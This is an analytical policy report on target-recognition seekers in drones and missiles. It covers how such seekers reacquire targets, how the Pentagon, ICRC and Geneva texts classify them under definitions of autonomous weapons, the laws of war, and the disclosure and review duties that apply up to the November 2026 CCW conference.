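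Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes a Lancet video from October 2023 in which the display put a green border around a rocket launcher and indicated that it had acquired the target. The crosshair then stayed on the launcher until the strike. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* points out that such a video can't show whether the software was steering the drone or only highlighting the target for the operator.

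The debris strike therefore has at least three possible explanations. The tracker may have drifted from the vehicle to the debris, just as a Maverick's tracker could slip onto a shadow. Recognition software may have classified the debris as a vehicle. Or the operator or the flight controls may have caused the turn. Only the second would be a recognition error, and nothing in the video alone makes it more likely than tracker drift.

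In February 2024, the journalist David Hambling noticed that the "target locked" message had disappeared from recent Lancet videos, and concluded that the Russians had withdrawn the software. Three drone experts told Breaking Defense that this was plausible or probable, but nobody outside Russia could confirm it without the drone's code or official documents. SOFX, a military news site, reported that later Lancets displayed the names of particular vehicles, which suggests that the developers kept working on recognition. One video of a failure can't show how often the software failed, especially since military units have little reason to publish their misses.

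### Decoys

An accurate hit can still waste a weapon if the target is a decoy. 19FortyFive described a video in which a Lancet drone struck an imitation of a Ukrainian air-defence launcher. If the operator chose the decoy, the drone hit the selected target and the mistake was the operator's.

Sources disagree about whether decoys fool software more easily than people. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian decoys regularly fool Russian operators and that machine vision is even easier to deceive. CSIS lists decoys and camouflage among the main problems for recognition, but also says that AI can detect fakes that people miss. Both sources could be right if they describe different decoys, or software before and after an update. CSIS says developers have to keep updating their models because each side keeps changing its methods, so a test result from last year may no longer apply.

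### Would a contrast tracker do worse?

There is a good case that recognition can reduce wrong hits. Unlike a contrast tracker, software that recognises vehicles could detect that the object in the gate is no longer a vehicle and stop the attack. Such software might have prevented the Maverick strike that destroyed a bush. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that AI on drones doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, because half of people are below average at any given task and software that beats that level already helps.

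Whether learned recognition helps depends on what the seeker is allowed to do with the result. In an invented example, an operator locks a contrast tracker onto a truck in each of 100 flights. The tracker stays on the right truck in 90 flights, drifts to something that isn't a vehicle in eight, and drifts to another vehicle in two. Suppose recognition catches 90% of the drifts to non-vehicles but wrongly rejects the right truck 5% of the time. If it can only stop attacks, it stops about 12. If it can also look for a new target, suppose it picks the wrong vehicle in 40% of those 12 cases and the right truck in the rest.

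| What the seeker can do | Hits the chosen truck | Hits something else | Stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow contrast only | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Also stop when the object isn't a vehicle | 85.5 | 2.8 | 11.7 |
| Also pick a new target after stopping | 92.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Recognition reduces wrong hits in both versions, but by much more when it can only stop an attack. The seeker that picks new targets hits the right truck most often, so an army might prefer it. Most of the contrast tracker's wrong hits were on things like bushes, and only two were on other vehicles. The seeker that picks new targets hits the wrong vehicle about 6.7 times, so it could put people in other vehicles in more danger even though it has fewer wrong hits overall.

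None of the tests above compared learned recognition with a contrast tracker on a target chosen by an operator. Safdar and colleagues compared detectors with one another, and CSIS compared software with human pilots. A fair test would lock both kinds of seeker onto the same targets in the same scenes, including places absent from the training images, civilian traffic, look-alike vehicles and cases where the target never reappears. Someone other than the manufacturer would choose the scenes and record which object the operator meant. The results would list hits on the chosen object, hits on each kind of wrong object, and stopped attacks.

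Such a test would be expensive with separate live flights. Testers would need about 430 flights for each seeker to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong hits from 10% to 5% at the usual level of statistical significance. Playing recorded approaches through the seekers would be much cheaper, since every recording can test both. But a recording can't respond to steering, so once a seeker turns toward another truck, the picture no longer matches what its camera would see. Testers would have to count the seeker's choice at that moment as the result.

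## Does a seeker that can switch targets still carry out the operator's choice?

A test can record which truck a seeker hits, but whether a hit on a different truck still carries out the operator's choice depends on what the operator chose. A seeker that finds the same truck again is finishing the operator's attack. A seeker that switches to another truck under a preset rule is selecting a target itself, unless the operator chose a definite group that includes that truck. Official definitions conflict on the case in between, where the seeker is looking for the original truck but has only weak evidence of which one it is.

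### Four ways to resume an attack

Suppose an operator locks a seeker onto one truck and smoke breaks the lock. The seeker then searches its acquisition basket, the area in which it can find and lock a target. Four things can happen next.

| Case | What the seeker does | Evidence that this is the chosen truck |
|---|---|---|
| A: same truck | Finds the chosen truck and recognises it by an instance match | Strong, if the truck has distinguishing marks |
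| B: lone truck | Finds only one truck and attacks it | A class match and the lack of other candidates |
| C: several trucks | Finds several trucks and attacks the likeliest | A class match and a predicted position |
| D: replacement | Attacks another truck, under its rules, because the chosen one has gone | None, and its rules require none |

In cases A, B and C, the designers want the seeker to find the original truck, so hitting any other truck is a mistake in those cases but a success in case D.

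Case B is less safe than it looks, because the lone truck may not be the original. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the chosen truck is still in the basket and, independently, a 20% chance that one other truck is there. If the seeker sees exactly one truck, then:

P(right truck) = (0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 0.90

On a busier road, where the chance of another truck is 50%, the answer drops to 70%, even though the seeker's image is the same in both places.

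### What the Pentagon means by selecting a target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) contains some of the most detailed definitions that any government has published. It is internal policy, not a law or a treaty, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not apply to the CIA. It does not ban autonomous weapons, although a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had believed that it did. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

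The label still matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous ones do not. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label.

The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and steer toward them, as long as the operator still decides which targets or groups to engage.

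A specific target group is a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, called this definition the most significant clarification in the new text. He wrote in *Noteworthy* that the term had caused considerable confusion when it was undefined.

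An operator who locks onto one truck has therefore selected an individual target, not every truck of that model, so Case D is autonomous. An operator who selects a convoy of six trucks has selected a group, so a seeker that loses one of them and attacks another of the six is still carrying out the operator's choice.

But the seeker then has to distinguish the convoy's trucks from other trucks. Matching the class isn't enough to do that, or to identify which truck the operator locked onto. Position and spacing may be enough for a column crossing empty desert, but on a road shared with civilian traffic, a civilian truck between two army trucks would match the class and position equally well.

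A target group can also break up before the weapon arrives. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The brigade selected a specific group, but the drones would now have to search for individual tanks that "supposedly" belonged to it. Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgement, even if the drones stayed inside their assigned search area. This is a version of case C in which the weapon is separated from its target by a delay rather than by smoke.

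The directive's definition of target selection has also changed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined it as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", which sounds like a decision. The 2023 version defines it as the identification of a target for engagement, which is something recognition software does. It makes more sense to count identification as selection only when it settles, for the first time, which object the weapon will attack than to take the new wording literally. The operator settled that in case A, and the seeker settles it in case D. Taken literally, the new wording would turn even case A into machine selection, since the software identifies the truck a second time. That can't be the intended meaning, because the same glossary allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify potential targets.

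### When the seeker searches again

The directive counts some weapons as semi-autonomous even though no operator locks them onto an object. A lock-on-after-launch munition may fly toward an area, switch on its seeker and attack what it finds there. It counts as semi-autonomous if its users rely on procedures that maximise the chance that only selected targets are in the area the seeker can search "when the seeker activates". The crew might, for example, fire only if the sighting is recent and no other vehicles are nearby.

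Those words fit a seeker that searches once. The directive has no separate rule for a seeker that loses its target and searches again some seconds later, over a different patch of ground.

It is more sensible to treat every new search as a new activation than to assume that activation happens only once. The crew's procedures then have to cover the basket as it will be at the time of each search. One could argue that the weapon met the condition if the chosen truck was alone in the basket at the first activation, since the sentence doesn't limit where the weapon may look afterwards. But that would make the condition nearly pointless for a seeker that can search repeatedly, and the main definition would still confine the weapon to selected targets.

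That is a demanding standard, because the area where the truck could be grows quickly. A truck that moves at 15 metres per second and can turn in any direction could be anywhere within 150 metres after ten seconds, an area of about 7 hectares. After 20 seconds the area is about 28 hectares. If other trucks are scattered at random, averaging one per 10 hectares, the chance that none of them is in the area falls from about 49% to 6%. In empty country, with one truck per 1,000 hectares, it falls only from about 99% to 97%. Motion prediction would narrow the search, and so would the fact that trucks mostly stay on roads, but the other trucks would mostly be on roads too.

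The directive sets no minimum probability. A crew could follow the best available procedure and still have only a 6% chance that the basket contains no other trucks, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose.

In case C, the seeker's image shows that the procedures have failed, since several trucks are in view, and another provision may then apply. The Department of Defense expects both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so should end the attack or get more input from the operator. The provision doesn't mention losing track of which object the operator chose, so a lawyer would have to argue that the truck's identity is one of those operational constraints. If that argument holds, a seeker facing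 four equally likely trucks should end the attack or get more input from the operator.

Scharre noted that the limit on area was new in 2023. The Pentagon also softened its commitment from measures that "ensure" such behaviour to measures that "provide sufficient confidence" in it.

### Intended to hit one truck, able to hit another

An autonomous weapon is defined by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do, so a seeker may fit both definitions. A contrast tracker that drifts from a truck to a bus has engaged something no operator selected, but it remains semi-autonomous because its designers intended it to follow the truck. Without the word "intended", nearly every homing weapon since Walleye might count as autonomous.

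The maker of a seeker that behaves as in case C can rely on the same word, by saying that the software was always meant to find the original truck. But the directive does not specify whose intention counts or how to establish it.

Philosophers distinguish between what people intend and what they merely foresee. A dentist foresees that drilling will hurt but does not intend the pain. Similarly, designers may foresee that a seeker will often pick the wrong truck from a group of four, but intend only that it pick the right one. One test of their intent is whether they would record a hit on another truck as a failure, which they would in case C but not in case D.

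It still matters which errors the designers foresaw. Suppose tests show that the seeker picks the wrong truck in 40% of its searches, and the designers still give it no way to reject every candidate. They have then accepted those hits in order to waste fewer missiles. The directive allows some of this, because it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it gives no figure for those levels. A maker's stated intention would be much more believable if the seeker could abandon an attack and if its test results listed wrong vehicles separately.

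Commanders and operators may also intend different things. For example, a commander wants a convoy destroyed and the operator locks onto the third truck, but the seeker loses it and hits the fourth. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against something that "commanders or operators did not intend" to be a target. The commander intended the fourth truck to be a target but the operator did not, and the word "or" leaves open whether the hit was unintended.

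Optional settings are easier to classify, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A missile with an optional "take a replacement" setting would need approval even if no crew ever switched it on. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets without help. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. Tan concludes that the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as well as its technical capacity. That describes the directive fairly well, but it means two identical drones could belong in different categories because their owners plan to use them differently.

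The 2012 text was stricter in one respect. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select and attack targets of their own when communications failed. The behavior it prohibited is close to case D in a jammed drone, and arguably to case C too. The 2023 version dropped this requirement. A drone built to take replacement targets would still be autonomous by definition, so the omission matters more for case C, where the old rule governed the design and the current definition depends on intention. Horowitz nonetheless described the update as "not a major policy change", and Human Rights Watch noted that it preserved the earlier definition of an autonomous weapon.

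On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year. The memorandum contains no instructions about target groups or repeated searches. It calls for faster adoption of AI that is, among other things, "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can do that while a missile without a data link is in flight. Applying this requirement to each attack would therefore rule out unsupervised reacquisition, but if the Pentagon applied it to a weapons programme as a whole, software updates between flights might be enough.

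Two proposals from outside experts could change the answers for cases C and D, which this report bases on the 2023 wording. Tan wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets as a separate weapon system, which would matter if a computer elsewhere on the network chose the replacement target and sent it to the seeker.

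### The Red Cross and Geneva definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons in 2021 as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensor data match a target profile, a generalised description of what it may attack. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

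In case A, the operator chose a specific truck, and the seeker stores a description of that truck rather than a generalised one, so the weapon probably falls outside the ICRC's definition. In case D, the profile is simply "truck" and the user doesn't know which one the weapon will hit, so it falls inside. Case C also seems to fall inside, because although the operator chose a truck, by the end the seeker is selecting its target using a general profile and a position estimate. Case B is borderline, because the profile is just as general but the operator has better grounds for expecting the weapon to hit one particular truck.

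The ICRC's definition, unlike the Pentagon's, is based on how a weapon works rather than what anyone intended, and it makes no explicit exception for a group of targets selected by an operator. If an operator picks a convoy and the seeker selects which of six trucks to hit, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It may well be autonomous under the ICRC's, because the user does not know which truck will match the target profile.

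Such a seeker would not be illegal just because it met the definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people, and restricting the rest. One proposed restriction would limit targets to objects that are military by nature. A tank meets that test, but a truck usually becomes a military target only because of what it carries or who is using it, so a seeker that accepts any truck would not comply. In its statement *Autonomous weapons* (November 18, 2026), the ICRC warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over force.

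International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A group of government experts has been working on one in Geneva for years. The group's 2025 draft text covered weapons that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention in those tasks.

The "and/or" affects whether the draft covers case A. If identifying and engaging a target is enough, the draft covers it, because the seeker identifies the truck again after the smoke and then attacks it. If the weapon must also select the target, the draft doesn't cover case A. The draft also says "can", so the maker of a seeker like the one in case C would have difficulty arguing that good intentions exempt it.

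The table gives the most natural reading of each text. None of these entries is an official ruling.

| Case | US directive (2023) | ICRC definition (2021) | Geneva draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same truck | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside | Inside only if identifying is enough |
| B: lone truck | Semi-autonomous, if procedures made other trucks unlikely | Borderline | Inside if identifying is enough; otherwise borderline |
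| C: several trucks | Disputed; depends on "intended" and on how often the seeker "activates" | Probably inside | Probably inside |
| D: replacement | Autonomous, unless the operator selected a group that includes it | Inside | Inside |

### What did the operator choose?

The definitions differ partly because people disagree about what an operator chooses by placing a marker on a truck. On one view, the operator chooses a kind of target, and the marked truck is only the nearest example. A commander who needs to stop an enemy's supplies may not care which of six identical trucks is hit first, and the operator may have picked one only because the marker had to go on something.

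The Dutch government's advisers on international affairs and international law came close to this position in a joint 2015 report. They argued that people can have meaningful control over an autonomous weapon by setting the criteria for its targets and making an informed decision to deploy it. They did not deny that the weapon selects the individual target, so their report gives more support to the claim that people control the weapon in case D than to the claim that the operator chose the replacement target.

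The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out in 1956 that someone who wants a sloop may want one particular boat or may be happy with any sloop. An operator who locks a seeker onto a single truck seems to want to hit that particular truck, having singled it out, but may have been willing to hit any truck in the convoy.

The operator's reason for choosing a truck helps to settle whether the choice extends to other trucks. An operator who picked the truck because it was part of an enemy convoy has the same reason to attack the next truck in that convoy, but not a truck outside it. An operator who watched soldiers load ammunition into one truck has a reason that applies only to that truck. The choice plausibly extends as far as the reason does. A seeker that stored only the label "truck" has no record of the reason, so it can't determine how far the choice extends.

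If selecting a kind of target counted as the operator's choice, an operator could select "enemy tanks" and leave the rest to the weapon, and almost no weapon would count as autonomous. The Pentagon's definition of a specific target group rules out selections that broad.

The physicist Mark Gubrud, a critic of autonomous weapons, argues that when a seeker switches targets, the machine, not the operator, selects the new one. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2015, he objected to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category because it includes missiles that must identify the target among the objects they detect after launch. He also warned that the category lets armed forces build weapons that need only a small change to become fully autonomous.

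Target-switching seekers illustrate that warning. The seekers in cases C and D could have the same camera, detector and motion predictor, and might differ only in a rule about whether to accept a truck known to be a different one.

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz argued in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that the important question is whether a person has decided to attack these specific targets. A homing missile searches a small area for a short time, so the person firing it will probably waste it unless they know of a particular target. This argument is good for an ordinary missile but weaker for a loitering munition that can lose track of a truck and keep searching for half an hour.

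The 2023 directive answers another part of the criticism. Its definition of a specific target group rules out the loosest interpretation, under which any tank of a given model could be the target. Its rule on modes requires senior officials to review a weapon with a setting for deliberately switching to a replacement target. Neither change addresses Gubrud's point about missiles that must work out which object is the target, because the missile in case C must do this and can still qualify as semi-autonomous.

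Taken strictly, however, Gubrud's argument covers too many weapons. Every tracker computes, many times a second, which part of the picture is the target. If that is selection, then even a Walleye selected its targets, and the term no longer distinguishes the weapons that worry people from those that have been in use for half a century.

A better test is whether the software can be wrong about which target the operator chose. In case A, the operator picked one truck, and the software is right only if it has found that truck. In case D, any truck that satisfies the rule is a correct answer, so the operator's pick no longer determines the target and the software is making a new choice.

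By that standard, the seeker in case C still works to carry out the operator's choice, but by guessing. Similarly, a postal worker who delivers a letter with a smudged address to the likeliest of four houses is trying to carry out the sender's wishes, but does so poorly if the letter could have been returned. The more a seeker's rules favor guessing when it could stop, the less its attack reflects the operator's choice.

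On a third view, the answer depends on what the operator knew and authorised. Suppose two operators lock identical missiles onto identical trucks, and both missiles hit a different truck in the same convoy. One operator had learned in training that the missile would do this and had switched the function on. The other expected the missile to fly on and miss. The first attack seems to carry out its operator's choice better than the second.

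This view fits well with the formula that Scharre and Horowitz proposed, because people can't decide to attack specific targets if they don't know what the weapon will do. The directive also supports it by calling for controls that clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

An operator who allows the missile to switch to another truck has authorised a selection, but the machine will make it. Similarly, an online grocery shopper who allows substitutions has no cause to complain about receiving a different brand of coffee, but the shop picked the brand. The operator may never see the truck that the missile picks, and may not know who is standing beside it.

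What the two operators knew and authorised therefore makes a large difference to how much blame each deserves. But it doesn't mean that either of them selected the second truck, unless the authorisation covered a definite group. There is also a risk that the authorisation becomes a default setting that nobody thinks about, much as operators can slip into approving whatever a cueing system marks.

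Each of the three views is therefore partly right. The operator's choice covers other targets when the operator actually chose a discrete group that includes them. Substitution outside such a group is machine selection, whoever authorised it. In cases B and C, where the seeker may be tracking the wrong truck, judging the decision to fire depends heavily on what the operator knew about the odds of that happening.

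### A different truck in a different place

The laws of war require an attacker to direct attacks only at military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. They don't require a weapon to hit the object its operator picked, so a missile that switches to another truck in the same enemy convoy may be lawful even though nobody chose that truck. A strike on the chosen truck may still be unlawful if the operator could see a full bus beside it when firing. Carrying out the operator's choice matters in law mainly because the operator's legal judgement was about that object in that place.

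The rule of distinction depends on whether the object is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and that destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A class match for "tank" is decent evidence of this, since few tanks are civilian, but a match for "truck" is poor evidence. The operator may have judged the original truck by its use, perhaps after watching soldiers load it, and the seeker has no such information about the replacement.

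Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the expected harm and the advantage can change when the seeker switches targets. For example, the operator may have chosen a truck carrying a radar in an empty field, and the seeker may switch to a truck carrying blankets next to a market.

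An attacker who knows that a seeker may switch ought to take the possible replacements into account before firing. Suppose the seeker has a 90% chance of hitting the chosen truck in the field, a 7% chance of hitting another truck in the same field, and a 3% chance of hitting a truck beside the market, where ten civilians would probably die:

expected civilian deaths = 0.90 × 0 + 0.07 × 0 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.3

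Lawyers don't decide proportionality with a formula, and this one shows why an average can mislead. In the 3% of flights that go wrong, ten people die for a truck that nobody would have attacked if they had expected ten deaths. Averaged over all flights, that is 0.3 deaths per attack, which might look acceptable for an important target. But an attacker who could have prevented the ten deaths by keeping the seeker from searching near the market would have a hard time using that average to justify the attack.

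The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. With a data link, an operator can look at the replacement target and make these judgements again. Without one, the crew has to make them before launch, for every place where the seeker might search. The crew can do that reasonably well for a short search over empty ground, but not for a long search over a town.

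Tan points out that if the drones in his example broke the laws of war while pursuing scattered tanks, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the original formation would be responsible. Similarly, an operator who approved a strike on a truck in a field could deny responsibility if the seeker switched to a truck beside a market.

Recognition could also help an attacker comply, because a seeker that recognises vehicles might detect a bus beside the chosen truck and abandon the attack. If a weapon can do this, doing "everything feasible" arguably includes using that ability. In a town, though, the attacker would need to know that a missile that abandons its attack will land somewhere safer than the truck it was aimed at.

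## Who has to be told when a seeker gains target recognition?

An American missile programme that adds target recognition to a seeker has to satisfy several offices inside the Pentagon, and Congress may hear about it too. Neither the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons nor the laws of war require anyone to tell the public or other governments. Outsiders mostly learn about such upgrades from the companies that sell them.

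Suppose the US Army already owns a missile that an operator locks onto a truck before launch. If smoke breaks the lock, the missile can only coast with its original software. A software update then lets the seeker search for objects of the same class and resume the attack on the most likely one, without changing how the missile looks.

### Inside the Pentagon

The programme first has to decide whether the updated missile is still semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. That depends mainly on whether its designers want it to find the truck the operator locked onto or to accept another target in its place.

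A semi-autonomous upgrade is exempt from senior review. Paragraph 2.2.b of the Department of Defense directive makes the acquisition chief responsible for guidance that requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't name anyone who must check this document. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if a military service or agency asks.

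If the update makes the missile autonomous, paragraphs 1.2.c(1) and 4.1.b require senior review even though the missile is old. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the update before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before fielding.

Updates to an approved weapon need a new review only if they take it outside the scope of its approval. Under paragraphs 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a, that can happen when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ". Adding a new class of target would plausibly require a new review, but retraining the software on more pictures of the same trucks probably wouldn't.

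A small software update may not trigger the first approval, which is required before formal development. Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, and a patch for a missile already in service may never have one. The approval before fielding is less likely to be missed, because it applies however the Pentagon acquired the weapon. Under paragraph 2.12.c, commanders in the field also need specific approval before modifying a weapon to work outside the exempt categories.

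Legal review applies more widely, because paragraph 2.9.c covers the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Army's lawyers should therefore see the update whichever label the programme chooses. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review under paragraph 4.2, but that waiver doesn't cover the separate requirements for legal review and testing.

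| Duty under the 2023 directive | Update stays semi-autonomous | Update makes the missile autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason for skipping senior review | Yes | Only if another exemption applies |
| Senior review | No | Yes, unless exempt or waived |
| Legal review | Yes | Yes |
| Testing of the change | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the public or other governments | No | No |

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 also requires annual reports to the congressional defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports might not cover a missile that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous, so the classification can affect what legislators learn.

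### Is "reacquire by class" a new operating state?

Paragraph 3.c of the directive covers changes to a weapon that has passed its initial operational testing. Testers have to check that a change hasn't degraded critical safety features, and to identify any new operating states. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". It uses the term "state transition matrix" for a record of which states can follow which.

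For the Army's missile, a simplified version of that record might look like this:

| Current state | Next state with the older software | Next state added by the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Coasting | None |
| Coasting | Tracking, if the target reappears where predicted | Class search |
| Class search | Did not exist | Tracking the likeliest candidate |

Under this division, "reacquire by class" is clearly a new state. A programme could avoid that conclusion by defining one broad "reacquiring" state that already included coasting, and treating class search as better software within it. But the directive calls for tailored testing of each "new or revised" state, and adding class search would at least revise the broad one. On a fair reading, then, the update seems to need extra testing either way.

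The amount of testing required is less certain. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides when these provisions apply, and a change to the matrix "may" require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

The choice of states also affects what the tests can find. A seeker is "tracking" whether it follows the operator's truck or has switched to another one, so testers who record only its activity would miss the switch. The directive's definition allows a state to have more than one part, so testers could record both the activity (tracking, coasting or searching) and the target's identity (confirmed, uncertain or known to be different). They could then count how often the missile strikes while the identity is uncertain.

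### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state does its own review and doesn't have to publish the result or submit it to an international body.

An old missile with new software may count as a "new weapon", but this isn't certain. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews of new weapons says that they should include existing weapons whose function has changed. A seeker that could only coast and can now search for trucks seems to meet that test. Only a minority of states are known to have a standing review procedure, and very few publish their findings, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a state reviewed a particular upgrade or what its lawyers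 concluded.

Governments discussed modifications in the expert group on autonomous weapons that meets in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for states to review changes with a "significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Searching by class after break-lock is such a change, but the clause covered only modifications to existing autonomous weapons. If the Army's missile wasn't autonomous before the update, only the draft's general clause on legal reviews could apply, and only if the update made the missile autonomous.

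The draft also encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" on legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. That would let governments compare how they carry out reviews without revealing the result of any review or the functions of any weapon.

The expert group's final report, adopted on September 4, 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its human operator, according to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record just before the adoption that this description depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on what a weapon is designed to do. The chair added that a class of targets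 does not count as a specific group chosen by people if the weapon itself determines what to attack within that class.

The updated missile would therefore probably count as autonomous under the Geneva text, even if the Army called it semi-autonomous. But the text creates no new legal duties, so the Army's classification would still determine which reviews take place.

Sari also points out that the final text describes an autonomous weapon as a "combination" of weapons and other components "operating together", where earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. If the new recognition software runs on the launching aircraft and guides the missile over a data link, the missile hasn't changed, but the aircraft's computer could count as part of the weapon and need an Article 36 review. Sari warns that in a large network, the combination may change from one attack to the next,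 so reviewers can't always know in advance what to review.

The review duty also varies between countries. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said in the same session that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. It added that the report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. The United States has not joined the protocol either, and reviews weapons under its own policy.

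### A British minister's answer

Britain has joined the protocol, but its government has published little about recognition in seekers. In 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty asked what progress the Ministry of Defence had made with machine vision for lock-on and the last phase of flight in one-way effectors (expendable strike drones). The defence minister Luke Pollard wrote that the ministry "continues to explore how machine vision technologies may enhance targeting processes". According to Allison, founder of the UK Defence Journal, Pollard added that "policy development is ongoing" with the ministry's lawyers to meet Britain's legal and ethical obligations.

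The answer shows that Britain is interested and had not finished its policy. It is less informative about the technology, because "machine vision" could mean a simple pixel lock that follows an operator's choice or software that finds its own target. Pollard did not indicate which the ministry meant. A follow-up question about whether a drone may attack a different vehicle after losing the first would have revealed much more, if the minister had been willing to answer.

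### What becomes public anyway

Budget documents can show that an army is paying for new seeker software. The US government must also notify Congress of large arms sales, and the notices list the buyer, weapon, quantity and estimated cost. Because these records are meant to help legislators control spending and exports, there is little reason for them to describe what a seeker does after break-lock. A modest software update may not be listed separately. Switchblade orders and their contract values are public, for example, but they don't show whether the weapon recognises targets.

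Rafael and Scaleout advertise functions that no contract notice would mention, such as ranking threats or changing targets in flight. But an advertisement may overstate what the weapon in service can do. Companies advertise what a customer might want, often for a whole product family, and seldom publish error rates. They also have little incentive to mention that a buyer asked them to remove a function.

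Foreign buyers may learn more in private. Under paragraph 1.2.e of the US directive, sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons go through the existing "foreign disclosure" process, in which officials decide what the United States may share with another government. The process doesn't require the seller to tell the buyer's neighbours or the buyer's own public.

The Geneva talks made no progress on transfers either. In September 2026 the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other issues from the draft report. The December version of that passage had called on states not to transfer autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Armenia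 regretted that the new draft did not address transfers or the risk of weapons being diverted to others.

### What Geneva decided in November 2026

The September report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Support for going further was broad. On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The chair, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft treaty protocol.

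The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Jurist reported that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. On November 21 the conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Governments will decide afterwards whether the instrument will be binding.

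Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a text shown at about 2 a.m. still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold, who supports a treaty, concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward".

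The current mandate goes only slightly further than the previous one, which asked the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, according to a CCW (2025) meeting report. They can now draft the instrument itself, but a single government can still stop it.

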